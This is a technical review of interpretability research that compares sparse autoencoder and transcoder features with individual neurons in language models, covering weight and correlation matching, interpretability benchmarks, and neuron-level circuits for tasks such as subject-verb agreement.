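In 2026, some researchers used "privileged" for parts of the residual stream that don't line up with its channels. One is a narrow set of directions linked to what a model can put into words. Another is the set of directions in which activations vary strongly after the direction of the predicted token has been removed. Rotating activations within this second set can change the model's next token.

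Coordinate kurtosis can't detect that activations lie in a low-dimensional subspace if that subspace is randomly oriented. Suppose all of a model's activations lie in a randomly oriented four-dimensional subspace of a stream with 4,096 channels. Almost every vector in that subspace has a kurtosis near 3, because its entries look like Gaussian samples. The variances of the activations along their principal components would reveal the subspace, since all but four would be zero.

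## Matching learned features to individual neurons

Kurtosis measures how concentrated a feature is, but it doesn't show which neuron the feature resembles or whether the two respond to the same text. Two other tests compare features with neurons directly. One correlates their activations over many tokens, and the other takes the cosine similarity between their weights.

Early studies mostly used correlation and found few features that resembled any neuron. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared weights instead and found that neuron-like features account for about half of the activity in the later layers of many transcoders.

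### Two tests that can disagree

For the correlation test, a researcher runs text through the model, records how strongly the feature and every neuron activate on each token, and looks for the neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's. The test can compare units from different layers because it needs only their activations.

However, the correlation falls if the neuron also responds to other things. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, and a neuron fires on all of those and some others, a fraction q in total. If each always fires at the same strength, their correlation is

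√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and a neuron is active on all of those tokens and on a fraction q overall, the correlation between their on-or-off activations is about √(p/q) when p and q are small. A neuron that responds equally often to Arabic and to each of nine other languages would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.32 with a perfect Arabic feature, even if the feature's decoder vector lay exactly along that neuron.

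That pair would count as a perfect match under the weight test. For an SAE trained on the hidden layer, the cosine between a decoder vector and a neuron's axis is the vector's entry for that neuron divided by the vector's length. A transcoder's vectors have one entry per residual stream channel, so researchers compare its encoder vectors with the neurons' input weights and its decoder vectors with their output weights.

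A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, so one may match a neuron when the other does not. *Aligned Training* reports that in ordinary SAEs, the two vectors are nearly at right angles for a substantial fraction of features.

### Early evidence from correlations

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether their SAE had merely rediscovered a few neurons that were already easy to interpret. They chose four features to study in detail because simple rules about characters could identify the relevant text.

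One feature responded to Arabic script. Its decoder vector had 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, while a random direction of length 1 in this layer of 512 neurons would have about 12. The feature was therefore more concentrated than chance but still spread across many neurons. The three entries largest in magnitude were negative, which means that the feature lowers the reconstructed activations of those neurons, so none of the three could be a neuron that detects Arabic by activating.

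Over about 40 million tokens, the neuron that correlated best with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small part of its activity. Bricken and colleagues also searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example containing Arabic.

The other features gave similar results. The neuron that best matched the feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The best match for the Hebrew feature was the same multilingual neuron as for Arabic, with a correlation of 0.1. By contrast, a second SAE, trained on a transformer with a different random seed, had matching features with correlations of 0.85 for base64 and 0.92 for Hebrew.

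They trusted correlation more than the largest decoder weight because in a few earlier cases correlation had found a similar neuron that the weights had missed. They suspected that the weights had missed it because neurons differ in scale. For example, suppose that whenever a feature fires, neuron A goes from 0 to 1 and neuron B goes from 10 to 12. If A is otherwise silent and B varies a lot for other reasons, A is the better match, but the decoder vector has a weight of 1 on A and 2 on B.

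Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the correlation test to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE had about a million features and read the residual stream halfway through the model. Since the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier MLPs, they compared a random sample of features with every neuron in every preceding layer. For 82% of the features, the most closely matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They inspected some of the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the feature and the neuron.

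These results show that most of the features don't duplicate a neuron's activity. They are weaker evidence about whether a feature's direction matches a neuron's. By the formula above, a feature that responds to one of a neuron's many meanings has a correlation below 0.3 with that neuron if the neuron fires more than about 11 times as often as the feature. A feature in the middle of the residual stream can also combine the outputs of neurons from several layers.

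### Two input directions for each gated neuron

Comparing a transcoder's encoder vectors with neurons requires knowing which input direction each neuron detects. A ReLU neuron has one input weight vector, but a gated neuron with activation σ(g)·u has two, w_gate and w_up, whose dot products with the input give g and u respectively.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the weight vectors of gated neurons in 12 models. In many neurons, the two input vectors were roughly orthogonal but still seemed to represent the same concept, so the neuron appeared to test for it twice. They also point out that a gated neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the sign of its activation.

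Shabalin and Piotrowski derived one input direction for each sign. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g·u. Its gradient with respect to the input is

u · w_gate + g · w_up

If g and u are equal, this points along w_up + w_gate. If u is negative and the same size as g, it points along w_up − w_gate.

For example, suppose w_gate and w_up have length 1 and are at right angles. An input of 3(w_gate + w_up) gives g = 3 and u = 3, so the activation is about 9. An input of 3(w_gate − w_up) gives g = 3 and u = −3, so the activation is about −9. An input along w_gate alone gives u = 0, so the activation is 0 however large the input is.

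Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units with opposite output vectors. The approximation works best when g and u are similar in size. In a sample of 300 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, the average input direction at high activations roughly matched the approximation's prediction.

### How common neuron features are

A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, features with high encoder and decoder similarities formed a separate cluster. A threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 usually isolated this cluster, though the best value was as high as 0.9 in some cases. These thresholds are far above chance. In a stream of 2,560 channels, the best match for a random direction among 20,480 others would have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

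Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of them at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over each half of the model's layers.

| Model | Share of dictionary, first half | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
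| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Their headline finding is that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers. At a threshold of 0.7, this was true of seven of the 13 transcoders, and the share in the second half of the layers ranged from 14% to 59%. The share was higher at a threshold of 0.6 in a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, where it rose from 58% in Gemma 3 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

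Duplicates account for part of that rise. At this layer, the 1B model's transcoder had about 1.1 neuron features per signed neuron, while the 27B model's had about 2.3.

Neuron features are usually least common in the earliest layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero to more than half by the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. In two of the 13 transcoders, however, the share was lower in the second half of the layers than in the first.

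All 13 transcoders were for dense base models, which use all their neurons on every token and have had no chat training. The text was mostly English, and the analysis covered only strong, infrequent neuron activations. In a preliminary test on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token, just 26% of the neurons in one layer had matching features.

### Whether matched pairs behave alike

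Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether a neuron's activation predicts when its matching feature fires. They measured this with AUC, the probability (0.5 by chance) that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't.

One comparison used feature-neuron pairs from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, all with a decoder similarity of at least 0.8 but with varying encoder similarity. The median AUC was only about 0.61 for pairs with an encoder similarity between 0.3 and 0.5, but 0.998 for pairs above 0.85. A close decoder match alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature and a neuron respond to the same text. Nanda classified his features only by their decoder vectors, so some of his one-neuron features may not fire when their neurons do.

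A case study of arithmetic tested whether matched features also affect the model's answers. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer that write to a small subspace of the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder that write to the same subspace. Of these, 63 had decoder vectors close to those of the addition neurons, while the other 24 were less closely aligned.

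| Removed from the model | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

They conclude that the 24 features are artefacts of incomplete training. The results don't fully support this, because removing these features along with the other 63 reduces accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 features may act as a backup, or the model may tolerate a small loss in this subspace but not a larger one.

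Another case study looked at features that track how far the model is into a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features followed the response of a single neuron. With a looser filter across all layers, only 27 of 142 candidates were neuron features.

### Stability and agreement with the MLP

As with the SAEs described earlier, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if both of its vectors had a close match in the other transcoder.

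The results depended on how the transcoder enforces sparsity. In a TopK transcoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, 9,800 of 32,000 features recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and slightly less than half of those were neuron features.

A JumpReLU transcoder instead gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. About 67,000 of its 262,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features didn't match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP. However, recurrence doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, since two transcoders trained on the same text could pick up the same pattern in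 the data.

They also tested whether transcoder features respond to small changes in the input in the way that the MLP does. The *Jacobian* of an MLP is a matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input, for inputs close to the current one. If feature f has encoder vector e_f and decoder vector d_f, the Jacobian of a transcoder is

J = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

where the sum runs over the features active on that token. Treating the two Jacobians as long lists of numbers, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the cosine similarity between them.

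In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together. Across the late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

This test gives neuron features some advantage by design, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a feature that copies an active neuron reproduces one of those terms. The small contribution of the other features is more informative, since features that combine neurons could also have reproduced parts of the sum. The test covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how well a transcoder predicts the effect of a large intervention.

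### The influence of the starting weights

The random seed may matter so much because many features stay partly aligned with their random starting vectors throughout training. The typical non-neuron feature in a TopK transcoder kept a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its starting vector, while neuron features kept almost none.

Leftover randomness could therefore hide some matches. Suppose an encoder vector is a mixture of its random start and one neuron's input direction, which are nearly at right angles. If its similarity with the start is 0.48, its similarity with the neuron is √(1 − 0.48²), or 0.88, which is above the 0.7 threshold for a match. It falls below the threshold only if the similarity with the start exceeds 0.71. The observed similarities with the start were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so leftover randomness on its own could hide a neuron in at most about three in ten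 of these features.

In the experiment described earlier, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call *neuron initialization*, they started the encoder vectors near neurons' input directions. This raised the share of features whose encoder similarity to some neuron was above 0.5 from 11% to 92%. The share for decoder vectors rose by a similar amount, even though those vectors started at zero. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner and had fewer features that never fired.

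The effect is smaller under a stricter definition of a match. In a sparser transcoder, 69% of the features remained unmatched even after neuron initialization when their encoder and decoder vectors both had to match the same neuron at a threshold of 0.6. The decoder vectors were less likely to converge to the matching neuron.

This kind of training can miss many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate an existing one with the same architecture and 10,240 neurons. The new MLP could have copied the original exactly, but only 73% of the original neurons had a match at 0.7. This fell to 28% when the new MLP had half as many neurons. The lack of a matching feature is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

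### Replacing the MLP with its strongest neurons

Researchers use transcoders partly to build a simpler substitute for a model's MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a substitute that keeps only the most active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128, and sets the rest to zero.

Each substitute received two scores. *Reconstruction error* is the fraction of the variance in the MLP's output that the substitute fails to capture. *Replacement error* is how much the model's predictions change when it runs with the substitute. This change is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

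Without any adjustment, the neurons did badly on both reconstruction error and replacement error. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons had lower replacement error than the transcoders but still had much higher reconstruction error. Further corrections lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the predictions.

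They infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison favours the neurons. They trained the linear map partly to preserve the model's predictions, and describe no equivalent step for the transcoders. Fine-tuning the transcoders in the same way might narrow or reverse the gap.

### Where learned features add something

Transcoders have a clearer advantage in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how well single neurons and single transcoder features detected 113 properties of text, such as its sentiment or language. Neurons scored higher on average for all eight models, but transcoders consistently did better on tasks that involved recognising a particular pair of words.

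One test used 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and compared text containing each pair with text containing only one of its words. Classifiers based on neurons still distinguished the two with an average AUC of 0.988. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. A neuron that responds to many phrases can separate one pair from similar text in a limited test without representing that pair specifically.

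The result also depends on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, but 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

A case study of the word "red" shows how a feature can combine neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fire in layer 22, none of which represents only "red". One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

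A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples all contained the word "red" and that didn't match any single neuron. The decoder vector of one was approximately

0.68 · (red/transparent) + 0.38 · (colours) + 0.15 · (rid/rig/rip) + 0.09 · (words with R)

This combination of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the red/transparent neuron alone. For the other feature, combining four neurons raised the similarity from 0.58 to 0.78. Such features are clearer than any of their individual neurons but still use only a few neurons.

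This kind of combination may be common. In one of the TopK transcoders, a feature's closest neuron was among the 128 most active on 64% of the tokens where the feature fired, compared with roughly 1% by chance. On 77% of those tokens, at least one of the next three closest neurons was also in that group. Shabalin and Piotrowski could push features towards combinations of four neurons during training with only a small increase in reconstruction error. They are unsure to what extent the original model represents features such as "red", and don't explain features that use dozens or hundreds of neurons.

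### Counting features and counting activity

Nanda's finding that 92% of SAE features are dense is compatible with these results because it is a share of dictionary entries, not of activity. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 7.2% of the dictionary but 53% of active features, so they fired about 14 times as often as other features on average. If Nanda's one-neuron features, 3.9% of the total, also fired 14 times as often as the rest, they would account for about 36% of the activity in his SAE, but he didn't report how often they fired.

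Transcoders also have a low share of neuron-like features when counted by dictionary entries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the decoder vectors of a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with the output vectors of the neurons in the same layer. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9 with any neuron. The remaining 31% fell in between, so the share that counts as neuron-like depends heavily on the cut-off.

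The models also differ. Nanda studied a model with a single layer of ungated neurons, whereas the highest shares of neuron features come from the later layers of much deeper models with gated neurons. Nobody knows whether a model's only layer should resemble an early or a late layer of a deeper model.

SAEs and transcoders also have different training targets. An SAE can use any directions that describe the activations compactly, whereas a transcoder has to imitate the nonlinear step that each neuron performs. Copying a frequently active neuron is a direct way to imitate that step.

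Finally, the two studies measured alignment in different spaces. Nanda looked at vectors in the hidden layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski compared vectors in the residual stream. If neurons 2 and 3 have identical output vectors, a hidden-layer vector of (1, 1, −1) writes the same vector to the residual stream as neuron 1 alone, because the contributions of neurons 2 and 3 cancel. Only a third of the hidden-layer vector's squared length lies on neuron 1, but its output in the residual stream has a cosine similarity of 1 with that neuron's output.

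## Whether neurons work as units of explanation

A feature can match a neuron exactly and still be a poor unit for explaining a model, for example if the neuron has several unrelated meanings. Researchers who call a unit "natural" usually mean one of three things, each with its own test:

1. People can interpret it. An annotator or a language model describes when the unit activates, and researchers check how well the description fits other text.
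2. It recurs. Researchers train a second network from a different random start and look for a unit that behaves the same way.
3. A few such units suffice to explain a behaviour. Researchers disable all the others and check whether the behaviour survives.

A unit can be easy to interpret without contributing to the behaviour being studied. For example, a neuron may fire on every comma but have no effect on that behaviour.

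### Rotating the neurons of a vision network

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether the neurons of an image classifier are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. Earlier work had found no difference between single neurons and random combinations of them.

They used AlexNet, a network trained to recognise types of scene, and studied a layer of 256 neurons. The layer is convolutional, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image. They also assembled a set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They scored each neuron in four steps:

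1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
2. Mark the parts of each image where the neuron exceeds that level.
3. Compare the marked area with the area labelled as a given concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover together, across all images.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for that concept.

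The threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. The layer's overall score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Bau and colleagues then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

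The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in practice in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by retraining the upper layers of a scene classifier. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

Kurtosis falls under rotation too, but differences in scale between neurons can raise it. Network Dissection compares the neurons with labels from outside the network, so differences in scale can't produce a high score. Network Dissection could also detect neurons that each represent one concept whose strength follows a Gaussian distribution, which kurtosis misses.

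The test has two main limits. A neuron that detects a concept missing from the labels scores nothing, and random directions are a weak baseline, because neurons could score well above them and still score below directions learned by a method such as an SAE.

The architecture alone also doesn't guarantee interpretable neurons. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors when they trained the same network with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5% compared with 50.0%). They suspect the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. The nonlinearity still acted on each neuron separately, so a basis can be privileged without its neurons being easy to interpret.

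### Rating neurons against learned features

In language models, neurons are usually compared with SAE features. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, one author rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rater saw text from 11 levels of activation strength, because a polysemantic neuron's strongest activations alone can suggest a single meaning. The score reflected how confident and specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the unit made more likely.

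The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval (one feature at one level of activation) scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was fairly small, with 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

A larger, automated test gave a less extreme result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether a token was one that the unit strongly promoted or a random one. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is hard to pass by accident because the SAE's training used no information about how its features affect the model's output.

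Ye and colleagues questioned whether this advantage holds in larger models. They ran neurons, SAEs and transcoders through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and scored neurons both with all of them included and with only the ten most active on each token. The table shows results from two of the tests for a middle layer of each model. The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict from a description whether a unit will activate. The probing score is the accuracy of simple classifiers that use a few units to detect properties such as sentiment.

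| Units | Explanation, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Explanation, Llama 3.1 8B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | not tested | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.751 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.656 | 0.837 |

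Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little advantage over neurons, but the advantage looks larger when both are compared with a random model's neurons. In Gemma, SAE features score 0.103 higher than the random model's neurons on the explanation score, while the trained model's neurons score only 0.031 higher. In Llama, the differences are 0.161 for SAE features and 0.095 for the trained model's neurons.

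Neither way of scoring neurons matches the SAE on both tests. Keeping only the ten most active neurons brings the explanation score within 0.01 of the SAE's but lowers the probing score below that of the random model. It also discards most of the layer's output. In Gemma, the ten neurons explain 16% of the output's variance, compared with 70% for the SAE.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests on one SAE with different random seeds and estimated that two single-run explanation scores need to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. By that rough guide, the gap between SAE features and all neurons is real, but the gap between SAE features and the ten most active neurons could be noise.

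The SAE's biggest relative advantage was on spurious correlation removal, a test that measures whether deleting a few units can remove a bias from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession. In Gemma, SAE features scored 0.170 and neurons scored 0.041. But Chanin found that at the default setting, two of four SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, and advises against using the test.

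Neurons did better than the SAE on *absorption*, which measures how far a simple concept, such as words starting with S, is split among several units. In Gemma, neurons scored 0.000 and the SAE scored 0.087 (lower is better). Neurons in the random model scored 0.007, though, so a good score doesn't require useful units.

Ye and colleagues also had an annotator look at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 200 units from Gemma, 50 of each type. The annotator found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons scored by the top-ten method, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. With samples this small, the true rates for neurons and SAE features could differ by almost 20 percentage points despite the similar counts. Sixteen of the 27 interpretable transcoder features were shallow, responding to surface patterns such as a particular word.

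These ratings cover only the strongest activations, where neurons compared best in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests. This partly explains why they differ from the ratings in Bricken and colleagues' study. The SAE features were also much less interpretable here than in that study, and 35 of 50 showed no clear pattern.

Neurons within a layer also vary in how interpretable they are. In a separate sample, a different annotator found no clear pattern in 41 of 50 neurons that lacked a similar transcoder feature, compared with 27 of 50 matched pairs. Neurons with a similar transcoder feature may therefore be unusually interpretable.

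### A study that favours features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ye and colleagues. They studied how Gemma 2 models recall facts by comparing SAE features from several parts of the model with neurons that an earlier method had linked to each fact. Deleting the features that a fact activated in the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of deleting the neurons.

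The features were also about four times as interpretable on average, with a score of around 0.6. The score is the correlation between a unit's actual activations and those that a language model predicts from an explanation. This measure is more demanding than Ye and colleagues' test, which checks only whether a unit is active, and it may lower the scores of neurons whose weaker activations have other meanings.

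Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing facts about five chosen relations with unrelated facts. The features linked to the chosen relations became more active as the share of relevant facts rose. The corresponding neurons were active even when the input contained no relevant facts.

The deletion results are less convincing. To delete a feature, Chen and colleagues set it to zero and replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Reconstruction errors could also have lowered the probability of the correct answer, whereas setting a neuron to zero adds no such error. The residual stream also carries the output of all earlier layers, so a feature there can combine the output of many neurons. This can't explain the whole difference between features and neurons, because features from the MLP itself had nearly as large an effect as those from the residual stream and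 were about as interpretable.

### Whether the same neurons recur

For the second sense of a natural unit, Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random seeds. They matched each unit in one copy with the unit in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

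The comparison favors features, because each had about 4,000 candidates in the other dictionary, while each neuron had 512. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. Narrow units may also be easier to match. If two networks each have a unit that fires only on one particular token, the units' activations correlate highly, however each network uses its unit.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar effects either. Two features that responded to abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the output were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in a citation, but differences in their small effects on thousands of irrelevant tokens dominated the correlation. When Bricken and colleagues instead weighted each feature's activation by its effect on the actual next token, pairs with similar activations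 usually had similar effects too.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features shared by two TopK transcoders were mostly neuron features. Both transcoders imitated the same MLP, so the neurons were fixed in advance. The result shows that transcoder training repeatedly finds those neurons, but not that another language model would develop them.

### Finding a small circuit of neurons

The best evidence for neurons concerns the third sense. A *circuit* is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

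They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. The procedure was as follows:

1. Measure the model's preference m, which is its score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.
2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to m, treating the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as separate units.
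3. Keep the k neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit. Fix all the others at their average activation over the dataset.
4. Measure m again on the test sentences.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

Here m(none) is the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. *Completeness* uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's neurons and leaves the rest free. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

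Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives 2, completeness is 0.5. The circuit is then nearly sufficient, but the model can also predict the verb without it to some extent.

Arora and colleagues first estimated contributions using *integrated gradients*. This method moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in the partner sentence to its value in the original, averages the gradient of m over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The resulting circuits of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of coordinates of the MLP's output. Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than those of neurons.

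They then switched to RelP, a method that needs only one gradient calculation. RelP makes the model nearly linear by treating attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the activation function as constants. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two numbers that both scale with the input. Doubling the input quadruples this product, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the neuron's actual activation. RelP halves the gradient to correct for this.

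With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. RelP's approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, because the final measurements use the original model. The earlier gap therefore came at least partly from the method for ranking neurons rather than from the neurons themselves.

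The result covers a narrow behaviour, because the 200 neurons in the circuit only have to determine whether a verb is singular or plural. The other neurons stay at their average activations over sentences of the same kind, so they can still supply what those sentences have in common, such as the information that a verb comes next.

A short list of neurons is also not an explanation by itself. When Arora and colleagues also traced the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

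They got closer to a readable explanation with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. They selected 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

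In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that individual neurons can have a recognisable causal role, but it provides little information about the other 234 neurons in the Texas example.

### Whether the privileged basis is the reason

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that circuits are smaller in the MLP's hidden layer than in its output because the nonlinearity makes the neuron basis privileged, while the output has no privileged basis. Their comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the two also differ in other ways, such as the number of coordinates (14,336 in the hidden layer and 4,096 in the output).

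The estimated contributions of neurons are more spread out than those of output coordinates, with more extreme values, and the highest-ranked neurons are distributed more evenly across the model's layers. These statistics explain why picking the top few neurons works well, but not why the contributions are so uneven.

A rotation like the one in Network Dissection would be a better test. Researchers would multiply the hidden layer's activations by a random rotation Q, estimate each new coordinate's contribution, fix all but the top k coordinates at their averages, and multiply by Qᵀ before the activations reach the output matrix. With no coordinates fixed, the model's behaviour is unchanged. The layer's width and place in the network also stay the same, so a larger circuit would have to come from the change of axes. Arora and colleagues don't report this control.

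A simplified calculation suggests how much the choice of basis could matter. Suppose that only ten neurons in a layer change between the singular and plural sentences, only these ten affect the verb, and each contributes a tenth of the effect. Nine neurons then account for 90% of the effect. A random rotation leaves the total effect unchanged but makes each coordinate's contribution proportional to the square of a Gaussian value. Reaching 90% then takes about 44% of the coordinates, or some 6,400.

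The calculation assumes that the task depends on only a few neurons, which is a stronger claim than saying the basis is privileged. If a rotation made the circuits much larger, it would show that this task's information lies close to the neuron axes, but not that the nonlinearity caused that alignment.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories with very wide MLPs that keep only the most active neurons on each token. Its neurons scored 43% higher on an automated interpretability test than those of an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. The ordinary model's neurons also have a privileged basis, so the difference in scores must come from something else, such as the MLPs' width or sparsity.

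Sparse activations don't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues trained models with very sparse activations, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They attribute this to the prediction loss, which can be lower when a neuron responds to several kinds of input.

### How a polysemantic neuron can serve one task

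The agreement circuits contain neurons with mixed meanings. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "are able to". In Arora and colleagues' analysis, this neuron had the highest estimated contribution of any neuron at the subject noun in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars".

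The second meaning doesn't interfere because the test sentences are all in English. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects in 1% of all tokens and on unrelated verbs in another 9%. Only 10% of its firings across all text are on plural subjects, but that share rises to 100% in a set of English agreement sentences that contain none of those verbs.

Several polysemantic neurons can also identify a single feature together. If one neuron responds to plural subjects and Spanish verbs, and another to plural subjects and chemical names, only a plural subject activates both. A later layer can detect when both are active.

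A neuron's strongest activations can therefore be a poor guide to its role in a circuit. One neuron in layer 30 has its strongest positive activations at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and its strongest negative ones on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. "The secretaries near the cars" contains neither, but the neuron still made the third-largest estimated contribution at the last word before the verb. Joined names usually take a plural verb, so the neuron may carry information about the coming verb that is missing from its description.

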